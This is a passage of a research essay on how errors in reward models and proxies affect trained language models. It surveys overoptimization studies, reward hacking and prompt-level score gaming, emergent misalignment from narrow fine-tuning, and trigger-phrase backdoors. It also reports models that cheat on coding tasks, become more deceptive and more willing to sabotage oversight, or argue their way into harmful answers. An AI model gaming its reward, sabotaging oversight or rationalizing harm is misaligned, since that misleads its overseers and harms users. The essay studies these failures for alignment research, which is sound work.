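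That limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. Restricting divergence to K nats separately caps the gain at √(2K) standard deviations, so allowing much more divergence than the logarithm of the number of comparisons has little benefit.

Returns to data diminish severely under this law. Repeating the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fits the smallest proxy almost as well and implies 150 million comparisons, so the exact form isn't settled. Under either form, the best U that an agent can reach improves smoothly as the proxy improves, with no sudden jump once the proxy is good enough.

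Average error was a much weaker predictor in a study of story writing, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). Its judges are language models that read two stories and pick the better one, some after writing out their reasoning. A gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, labelled pairs of human-written stories. The study trained smaller judges on those labels, then used each one to train a writer.

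One judge with 4 billion parameters that reasons in writing agreed with the gold judge on 60.0% of pairs before training and 83.2% afterwards. The writer that learned from the trained judge peaked at a rating of 803 from the gold judge, on the Elo scale used in chess, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the writer that learned from the untrained judge. On the usual Elo scale, a drop of 302 points means the writer at its peak would beat its later self about 85% of the time.

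Judges that answered without reasoning agreed with the gold judge less often, but their writers had higher peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. So a smaller average error on human-written stories didn't reliably make a judge safer to optimize. The sampling distribution was again the weakness, because the writers soon produced stories unlike those in the test.

The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less conclusive than it looks, because they were also trained by different methods. The gold judge may also share biases with the judges that did better, since all of them answer without reasoning. It agrees with the Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but its reliability on heavily optimized stories is unknown. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive.

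*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which selection on an imperfect proxy can raise U and then lower it, raise it steadily, lower it from the start, or lower it and then raise it.

### Exploits in current language models

Many developers now grade answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. In one run described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions improved on a separate gold test until about step 240, when its gold score was 31.2% and its proxy score, based on the training rubric, was about 60%. The rubric therefore already overstated performance by about 29 points when the gold score peaked. By step 600, the proxy score had risen to 72% and the gold score had fallen to about 28%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.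 The study varied optimization pressure through the length of training, and the two runs show that the loss from the same method can differ greatly between subjects.

Optimization can exploit a score without changing the model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an automated search that edited a model's prompt. One edit raised a score for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% because the model began to mimic the expected vocabulary. The model was no more precise at identifying defects, the real task, which makes this the mildest form of causal failure.

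In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems doing things their developers didn't expect, drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers. In one, a game-playing agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game to make it appear that it had succeeded. They argue that large models trained on internet data still exploit flawed objectives and can be better at it than older systems. The collection supports the claim that such exploits are possible in many kinds of system. But researchers remember and retell the surprising cases, so we can't tell from 26 stories how often exploits happen or how large an error it takes to cause one.

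### Rewards that are wrong at random

Developers often train language models to write code by rewarding them when their programs pass automatic tests. These tests sometimes pass wrong programs and fail correct ones. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted such rewards to find out whether noise only slows learning or also changes the final result.

Their analysis depends on a single number, J, the share of correct programs that pass minus the share of wrong programs that pass. If 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones pass, J is 0.6. If U is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, then V averages 0.9 for correct programs and 0.3 for wrong ones, or 0.3 + 0.6U. This is U on a different scale, so a maximizer of average V would do exactly what its designers want, even though the tests often give the wrong verdict.

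If J is zero, V has the same average for every program, so the model has nothing to learn from. If J is negative, V is higher on average for wrong programs than for correct ones, and the model learns to write wrong ones. The theory therefore predicts that accuracy eventually approaches 100% for any J above zero and 0% for any J below it. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python at several levels of noise. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

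Moving J from 0.01 to −0.01 reverses the final result on every problem, just as changing εR to −εR does. But in a training run of fixed length the change is much more gradual, because a model with J near zero learns or unlearns very slowly. If the tests wrongly fail 10% of correct programs, raising the share of wrong programs that pass from 10% to 50% cuts J from 0.8 to 0.4, and late in training the model takes about twice as long to reach the same accuracy.

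The experiment varied the size of the error but kept the training method the same. The errors were large by most of the earlier definitions, because V was off by the whole scale whenever a test result was wrong. They were harmless when J was positive because they didn't favour any particular kind of wrong program. An incorrect program written to pass the tests every time would average 1.0, compared with 0.9 for a correct program, so a maximizer would choose it even though J over all programs was still clearly positive.

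Random mistakes in a reward model's training data seem to have similarly mild effects. In one set of experiments, Aouad and colleagues used noisy preferences, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The peak gold score still grew roughly in line with √(ln M), although the fit was slightly looser.

### Errors that help a learner

Some errors even speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient methods, the usual reinforcement learning methods for language models. These methods make an answer more likely if its reward is above the model's current average. In the simplest case, the adjustment to an answer is proportional to its current probability times the gap between its reward and that average.

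Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best answer gets a push of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre one gets 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, over 17 times as much. The model therefore settles on the mediocre answer. Once it gives that answer nearly every time, the updates become tiny, so it almost stops improving.

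If V also scores the mediocre answer at −1, the push on it becomes slightly negative, and the model moves straight towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that this can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. They confirmed the effect in small simulations with the same three rewards.

The uniform error in this example is very large, at 1.8 on a scale of 2. It would not affect a full maximizer, because the best answer has the highest V either way. The benefit exists only because the learner maximizes imperfectly.

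They identify two kinds of error that usually do almost nothing:

- V misjudges a poor or middling answer but still scores it below the model's current average, so the answer generally loses probability anyway.
- V misjudges an answer that the model hardly ever gives.

The second kind matters for the worst-case proofs. An agent trained this way may never find the few greatly overvalued answers that would ruin a full maximizer. But this protection may not last through long training. In the proof, keeping the same guarantee for each extra unit of training time requires the misjudged answers to start out at least 22,000 times less likely. Real models may stay safe for longer than the proof guarantees.

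An error in the objective can harm a trained agent even when it wouldn't affect a maximizer. Shang and colleagues showed this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on instructions with two requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. U is 1 if the model meets both requirements and 0 otherwise. One version of V gave half credit for meeting one requirement. That doesn't change which answers are best, so a maximizer would have no regret. But when one requirement was much easier than the other at the start, the model could get stuck meeting only the easy one, whereas it learned to meet both with all-or-nothing rewards. When the requirements were about equally easy, both kinds of reward tended to work.

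The theory assumes a simple kind of model, a single prompt and exact updates, so Shang and colleagues also tested it on ordinary language models. They trained four models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as U. Reward models are usually measured by how often they rank pairs of answers correctly. When Shang and colleagues adjusted this measure to ignore the harmless kinds of mistake, it usually predicted the gain in U better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. In the small random environments of Skalse and colleagues, distances between reward functions had predicted regret about twice as well.

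### How near these tests come to a small error and a full maximizer

An ideal test would have an exactly known U, a V that moves away from it in tiny steps, and an agent that really does maximize V. Each experiment lacks at least one of these. Pan and colleagues knew U exactly because they wrote it, but they compared only a few fixed proxies, all with sizeable errors. Studies with a gold model can measure the effects of optimization pressure in fine detail, but their U is a network with faults of its own. More data brings a learned proxy closer to U, but researchers can't set its error to an exact value such as 1%. Even the trained judge in the story experiment disagreed with the gold judge on one pair in six.

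Best-of-n comes closest to true maximization, since it always finds the highest V among its candidates. But its feasible set is only a few thousand answers that the starting model was already likely to write. Reinforcement learning can go much further from the starting model, but it may stall or miss the policy with the highest V. If U stays high during such training, V may be a good objective, or the agent may have failed to find V's worst flaw.

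Karwowski and colleagues came closest to the ideal, because they knew U exactly and used problems small enough to optimize well. But their ten proxies are too few to show the exact shape of the curve near zero.

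## Using the predictions to judge language models trained to have a character

Many developers now train language models to show a stable character. They describe traits such as honesty and kindness in a document, often called a constitution, and train the model until its answers fit the description. Some people expect small mistakes in this training to do less harm than small mistakes in a maximizer's objective.

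### The case for virtues, and the replies

*Aligning to Virtues*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that common-sense virtues such as integrity and kindness would be a better target for an AI than a set of outcomes to pursue, a set of rules, or its users' orders. One reason is that virtues are "robust to a wide range of possible inputs". For example, someone strongly committed to honesty will find it much harder to come up with an argument for telling a white lie than someone who cares only about consequences. The essay therefore predicts that AIs that start out virtuous will keep their values more easily, even when people try to train them to cause harm.

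The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* offers a mechanism. A kind agent wants more kindness in future but pursues it only by kind means, which the essay calls "promote x x-ingly". When kind acts lead to more kindness, this reinforces the habit of acting kindly. An agent that simply maximizes some good lacks this protection, because its methods may acquire aims of their own. The essay's example is a democratic government that sets up a secret police to kill opponents of democracy, and pays it more whenever it reports finding one. The police may eventually distort the policy they were meant to serve.

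Both essays are about how hard it is to change a character, whereas graceful degradation is about how behaviour worsens once the character changes. A character might resist bad training for a long time and then get worse in every area at once, or it might change immediately but only slightly and in one area. Neither essay measures resistance to change or graceful degradation.

The Gradient also proposes a decision rule. The agent gives each action a bounded score for how kind it is, adds a more tightly bounded score for the future kindness it should lead to, and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose the first score runs from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.2. The agent then never gives up more than 0.2 of present kindness, however wrong its forecasts are, because the second score can't make up a larger difference. But the rule doesn't protect against mistakes about what is kind,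 so an agent that badly overrates the kindness of serving peanut noodles will serve them. In a footnote, The Gradient accepts that one can still describe this kind of reasoning as maximizing a utility function, though an unnatural-looking one. The worst-case proofs about maximizers therefore apply to it too.

Several readers of *Aligning to Virtues* were unconvinced. One pointed out that people agree on the names of virtues but disagree enormously about how to apply them. Another argued that virtues are also subject to Goodhart's law, as when courage turns into recklessness, and that a virtuous agent can reinterpret its situation to suit itself. It might decide, for instance, that an opponent has broken his word, so attacking him is just. The same reader thought that anyone who could train virtues reliably could probably train an AI directly to value what people value. A third called reinforcement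 learning almost inherently corrosive to virtue, arguing that it wears down any inclination to resist temptation. A reader of The Gradient's *the reasonable effectiveness of virtue*, a newsletter version of the other essay, liked the formula but doubted that this way of reasoning is natural for AIs.

*Aligning to Virtues* concedes that virtues leave an AI more leeway, which makes it harder to tell whether training has worked. This is a problem for any test of the claim, because nobody can say how far a model is from doing what a kind model should do in a given case unless people agree on what that is.

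### What each side predicts

The results on maximizers suggest four things to look at. The table separates maximizers whose error is large somewhere from those whose error is small everywhere, because the two should behave very differently.

| What to look at | Maximizer, V badly wrong somewhere | Maximizer, V nearly right everywhere | Character that degrades gracefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where behaviour changes | Wherever a change raises V, even far from the mistake | Possibly in many places, but the total loss is small | In or near the situations where the training was wrong |
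| Loss as the error grows | Often none up to a threshold, then a jump | At most twice the uniform error | Roughly proportional to the error |
| Loss as pressure grows | U may rise and then fall, sometimes to the worst feasible value | U never falls more than twice the uniform error below an earlier level | About the same at every pressure |
| Kind of misbehaviour | Skilled and consistent pursuit of V | Skilled, and nearly as good as intended | Lapses by a model that otherwise acts as before |

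The last column is stricter than anything in the two essays, but a character would have to behave roughly like this to have a clear advantage over the maximizer in the second column.

Where behaviour changes does not by itself show whether a system is a flawed maximizer. A maximizer that overrates noodles changes only the dinner, unless changing the shopping or the seating also raises V. It would rearrange the seating only to help it serve the noodles. To recognize a flawed maximizer, we would therefore want to see many changes that serve a common purpose.

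### Why a gentle curve proves little

Suppose researchers train a model to have a character, add a few mistakes to the training and find that the model gets only slightly worse. The dinner program can produce the same result. The next table shows the program's expected U as the score of the peanut noodles rises from the correct value of 0, while every other dish keeps its correct score.

| Score given to the noodles | Expected U at pressure 10 | Expected U at pressure 100 |
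|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.14 |

The program seems to degrade gracefully at a pressure of 10, but the same objective leads to disaster at a pressure of 100, and a tester who stopped at a score of 0.90 would miss this. If the error is small everywhere, the curve is gentle at any pressure. A gentle curve in a character-trained model therefore shows an advantage only if a maximizer with a comparable error does worse under comparable pressure.

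Many tests of language models collect a few ordinary answers to each question, so they don't test the model's judgment very hard. Carlsmith's AI with slightly wrong concepts of helpfulness and honesty would probably do well on them too. If the model does well only because it isn't searching hard, a quantilizer or a maximizer that stops early would do well for the same reason.

Defenders of character training could reply that this is its benefit, since a good character lets a model be useful without a ruthless search. They may be right, but to check, researchers would have to compare a character-trained model with an equally useful limited maximizer.

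### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialized set of examples, has produced striking evidence against graceful degradation. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code (recounted in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

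Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on bad advice has the same effect. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them with 44 prompts that might bring out misbehaviour. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

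To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and was more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. They suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers in a narrow area strengthens a character that would plausibly give them, which also brings out the rest of that character's behaviour.

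They also mixed right and wrong answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but with code it didn't appear until 75% was insecure. The toxic persona feature was already more active with 5% wrong answers, when the misalignment score was still zero. A misalignment score that stays near zero therefore doesn't show that training left the model unchanged.

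Wang and colleagues retrained the model they had trained on insecure code, this time using secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1% after only 35 steps of four examples each. The same amount of training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, lowered the score to 0.5%. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Training in an unrelated field apparently did more to suppress bad behaviour outside coding than to undo the tendency to write insecure code.

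*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about quick repairs. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the responses differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. Even when a quick repair is genuine, it means that a small amount of training can make a model's behaviour much better or much worse.

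Nadaf looked for the relevant structure before any harmful training. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answers twice, first after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless, then after one describing the same speaker as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity gave a small set of directions that overlapped heavily across four unrelated fields. Blocking these directions throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

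In the reverse experiment, Nadaf added the directions to the original model's activity at five increasing strengths. The misalignment rates were 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, rising slowly at first and then steeply, without a sudden jump. At least 98% of the answers were still coherent, and a random direction of the same size caused no misalignment. A maximizer that chooses partly at random can produce a similar curve as the score of one bad option rises, so we can't tell from the shape which kind of system this is. There is also no known way to convert the strength of the added directions into an amount of bad data or an error in an objective.

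Another weakness of the blocking experiment is that it also wiped out the narrow bad behaviour the fine-tune was meant to teach, so the model may simply have been unable to learn from the fine-tune. All of Nadaf's measurements come from one fairly small model.

### A new character or a broken one

A model could misbehave broadly because it has adopted a bad character, or because it has partly lost the ability to maintain any character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested the second idea on four large models. They fine-tuned one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy then played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. As each character, it answered a 30-question survey about moral values, with each question asked ten times.

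The insecure-code models gave cruder answers. GPT-4o chose one of the two ends of the scale 73% of the time after training on insecure code, up from 19%. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same character, and Costa and Vicente's measure of consistency fell by 75% on average. But training on secure code also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers to 48% and cut average consistency by 60%, so fine-tuning of any kind caused much of the damage.

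GPT-4o's repeated answers differed by at least four points on a scale of 0 to 5 for 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question, but for only 2 after training on secure code. None of the four models did detectably worse on a general knowledge test, so they had not simply become less capable. The original models rated care and fairness low when Costa and Vicente asked them to play toxic characters. The insecure-code models, answering as themselves, still rated both highly, so they don't seem to have simply adopted one of those characters.

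Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found something closer to a coherent bad character when they fine-tuned two smaller models on answers written in an evil character. These models were much more misaligned and did about as well as before on general knowledge, while models fine-tuned on wrong advice were hardly misaligned but became less knowledgeable.

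Su and colleagues also trained models on 500 harmful answers to prompts with a trigger phrase and 500 good answers to the same prompts without it. These models showed the bad character when the prompt contained the phrase and behaved almost normally otherwise. A test that samples only ordinary prompts can miss this kind of fault, just as sampling can miss the thin spike in the worst-case proofs.

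### Whether a flawed maximizer would behave this way

A maximizer whose objective was to give bad car advice would change its other behaviour only if that helped it give bad car advice, and suggesting a bank robbery wouldn't help. The models' misbehaviour is broad, as it would be in a wholesale flip, but most of it has no apparent connection with the score or examples used in training.

Perhaps the training taught the models a more general objective, such as causing harm. This would resemble the maximizer with a minus sign in front of its objective, and it would explain the breadth of the harmful behaviour. But a full maximizer of harm would do harm whenever it could, whereas these models gave acceptable answers most of the time. A skilled one would also have reason to hide its intentions from the people testing it, but these models openly made harmful suggestions, such as robbing a bank.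 An agent that chooses partly at random could produce the intermediate rates of harmful answers, but randomness alone would not explain why the models became less consistent when they played other characters.

The evidence fits better with the model shifting among characters it already knew and, in some cases, also keeping to any of them less consistently. The maximizer models describe a different failure. The evidence counts against the idea that errors in a trained character always stay local, but it doesn't show that *small* errors spread, because training on thousands of bad answers is a large intervention.

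One result from Wang and colleagues does look more like the behaviour of a flawed maximizer. Models they trained to cheat on real coding tasks scored 0% on the main test of broad misalignment, but were more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Both traits could help a cheater get a reward.

### A share of bad data is not an error in an objective

The share of wrong labels is a poor guide to what a maximizer would do, so 25% bad data should not be treated as a 25% error. By Rad and colleagues' analysis of unreliable tests, a grader that is wrong at random 25% of the time would not mislead a maximizer of average reward at all. But a single misjudged setting out of 1,024 was enough to make the railway agent crash the trains.

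It isn't a reliable measure for fine-tuned models either. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), none of the training examples were bad in their original setting, yet misaligned answers on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. The models had carried over behaviour from a context where it was appropriate to one where it wasn't.

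How harmful the training examples look is also a poor guide to how much broad misalignment they cause. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared four kinds of training data. Bad medical advice caused broad misalignment in 21.7% of answers. Financial advice, which was more openly harmful, caused it in 13.9%, and advice on extreme sports, the most openly harmful, caused it in 6.4%. Insecure code looked the least harmful and had almost no effect.

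The amount of training also matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes models that became misaligned after 40 steps of training on insecure code. Stopping at step 8 avoided the misalignment and preserved their performance on the task. The share of bad data was the same in both cases, so a test that varies only this share may miss much of what determines the result.

### Character training against an opposing reward

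A more direct test of the claim trains a model to have a character and then rewards it for violating that character. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution with five rules, including rules against causing harm and against gaming evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. They gave the original gpt-oss-20b the same reinforcement learning.

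After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of the new rewritten requests and the character-trained models to 60%. By 120 steps, the rates were about the same. Continuing to reward answers that followed the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change further, but the rate still reached 65%. A model trained without the rule against harm was about as resistant, so the resistance didn't come from that rule in particular.

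Before giving a harmful answer, the character-trained models also usually argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". Their reasoning included such an argument in 92% of these cases, compared with 34% for the original model. This looks much like the reinterpretation that the critic of virtues predicted, and it is a more skilled kind of failure than the inconsistency that Costa and Vicente found.

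Parts of the character did survive. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for cheating on coding tasks. The character-trained models learned to cheat, but on text-based tasks unlike those in training, they cheated about half as often as the original model given the same training. After the training on harmful requests, the original model lied more on a test of honesty, but the character-trained models lied about as often as before. But all the models took harmful actions more often in a simulated workplace test, and a preference for America that the constitution had taught often faded.

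This is some evidence that character training limits the spread of a bad lesson. But the experiment penalized harmful answers to requests not written as maths problems, so it partly trained the models to confine the new behaviour to maths problems. The comparison model was also an ordinary language model, not a maximizer. Other studies that Khursheed and colleagues review differ on how well such training lasts. In one, a small fraction of conflicting data erased the effects of earlier alignment training, while in another, the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later reinforcement learning.

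Training on good behaviour can also generalize beyond the training examples. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) replaced 5% of a standard training mixture with examples that reward beneficial traits. The resulting model beat one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 tests outside the training data, and by 9.1 percentage points on average over all 53. According to Khursheed and colleagues, models trained this way also resist harmful fine-tuning better. This supports the claim about resistance, but again there is no comparison with a maximizer.

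### A fair comparison

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, wrote four constitutions, based on consequences, duties, virtues and obedience to humans. They fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples for each constitution, using the same prompts throughout. Half of the examples concerned safety, and these covered either many kinds of harm (broad training) or just one (narrow training). Even the narrow training improved safety in general. But the constitutions that did best after broad training were not always the best after narrow training, so results close to the training data may not show which approach will work best elsewhere.

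Del Pinal and colleagues trained the model with the consequentialist constitution to answer as a consequentialist would. That training gives it another kind of character, so it can't stand in for a maximizer. A fair test needs a system that actually searches for the outcome with the highest V.

Suppose researchers build a simulated meal-planning service in which they know the true utility of every possible plan. One system searches for the plan with the highest V. The other is a language model trained on examples of good planning, with a constitution that tells it to be considerate and honest. The two should achieve about the same U when no errors are added, so that neither looks safer merely because it does less.

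The researchers then give both systems the same mistake. They could lower the weight that V puts on allergies and have every training example for the character show the plan that this faulty V ranks first. They would report V's uniform error, its average error and the share of examples that changed. They should lower the weight in small steps at first, perhaps to 99%, 98% and 95% of the correct value, and then make larger cuts. If they used steps only at 25% and 75%, they might not be able to tell a sudden jump from a steady rise.

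At each error size, researchers should test both systems under several levels of optimization pressure. The maximizer could choose among 10, 1,000 or 100,000 plans. The character-trained model could choose the most considerate plan from the same lists, which would show whether a wider search exposes a flaw in its idea of consideration. A virtuous planner might never choose that way, so the researchers should also let the model work in its own way, with increasing time and better tools. A third version of the test could reward both systems for completing tasks and measure them at several points during training.

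Breadth and severity need separate scores. On a test of 50 kinds of behaviour, one system might get worse by 1 point on 40 of them, and another by 40 points on a single one. Both lose 0.8 points on average, but the first error is widespread and the second is severe in one place. The worst single outcome should also have its own score, because one severe failure can matter more than many mild ones.

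Fine-tuning on harmless data also changes models, as the secure-code results show. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) therefore counts misalignment as having emerged only if the change is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning produces in the same model. A fair test could use the same rule for each kind of behaviour. It should also keep response lengths equal, repeat each training run several times and search for triggers. Rare failures need large samples, since if a model fails once in 1,000 independent answers, a tester needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

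The test is informative only if some of the errors and pressures are large enough to make the maximizer collapse. If both systems decline gently throughout, the researchers learn only that the errors were mild or the pressure was low. If the maximizer collapses and the character-trained model still makes decent plans, the character has an advantage at that level of pressure. The result could also be mixed if the maximizer ruins the dinners and leaves everything else alone, while the character-trained model plans slightly worse dinners but starts to lie about unrelated matters.
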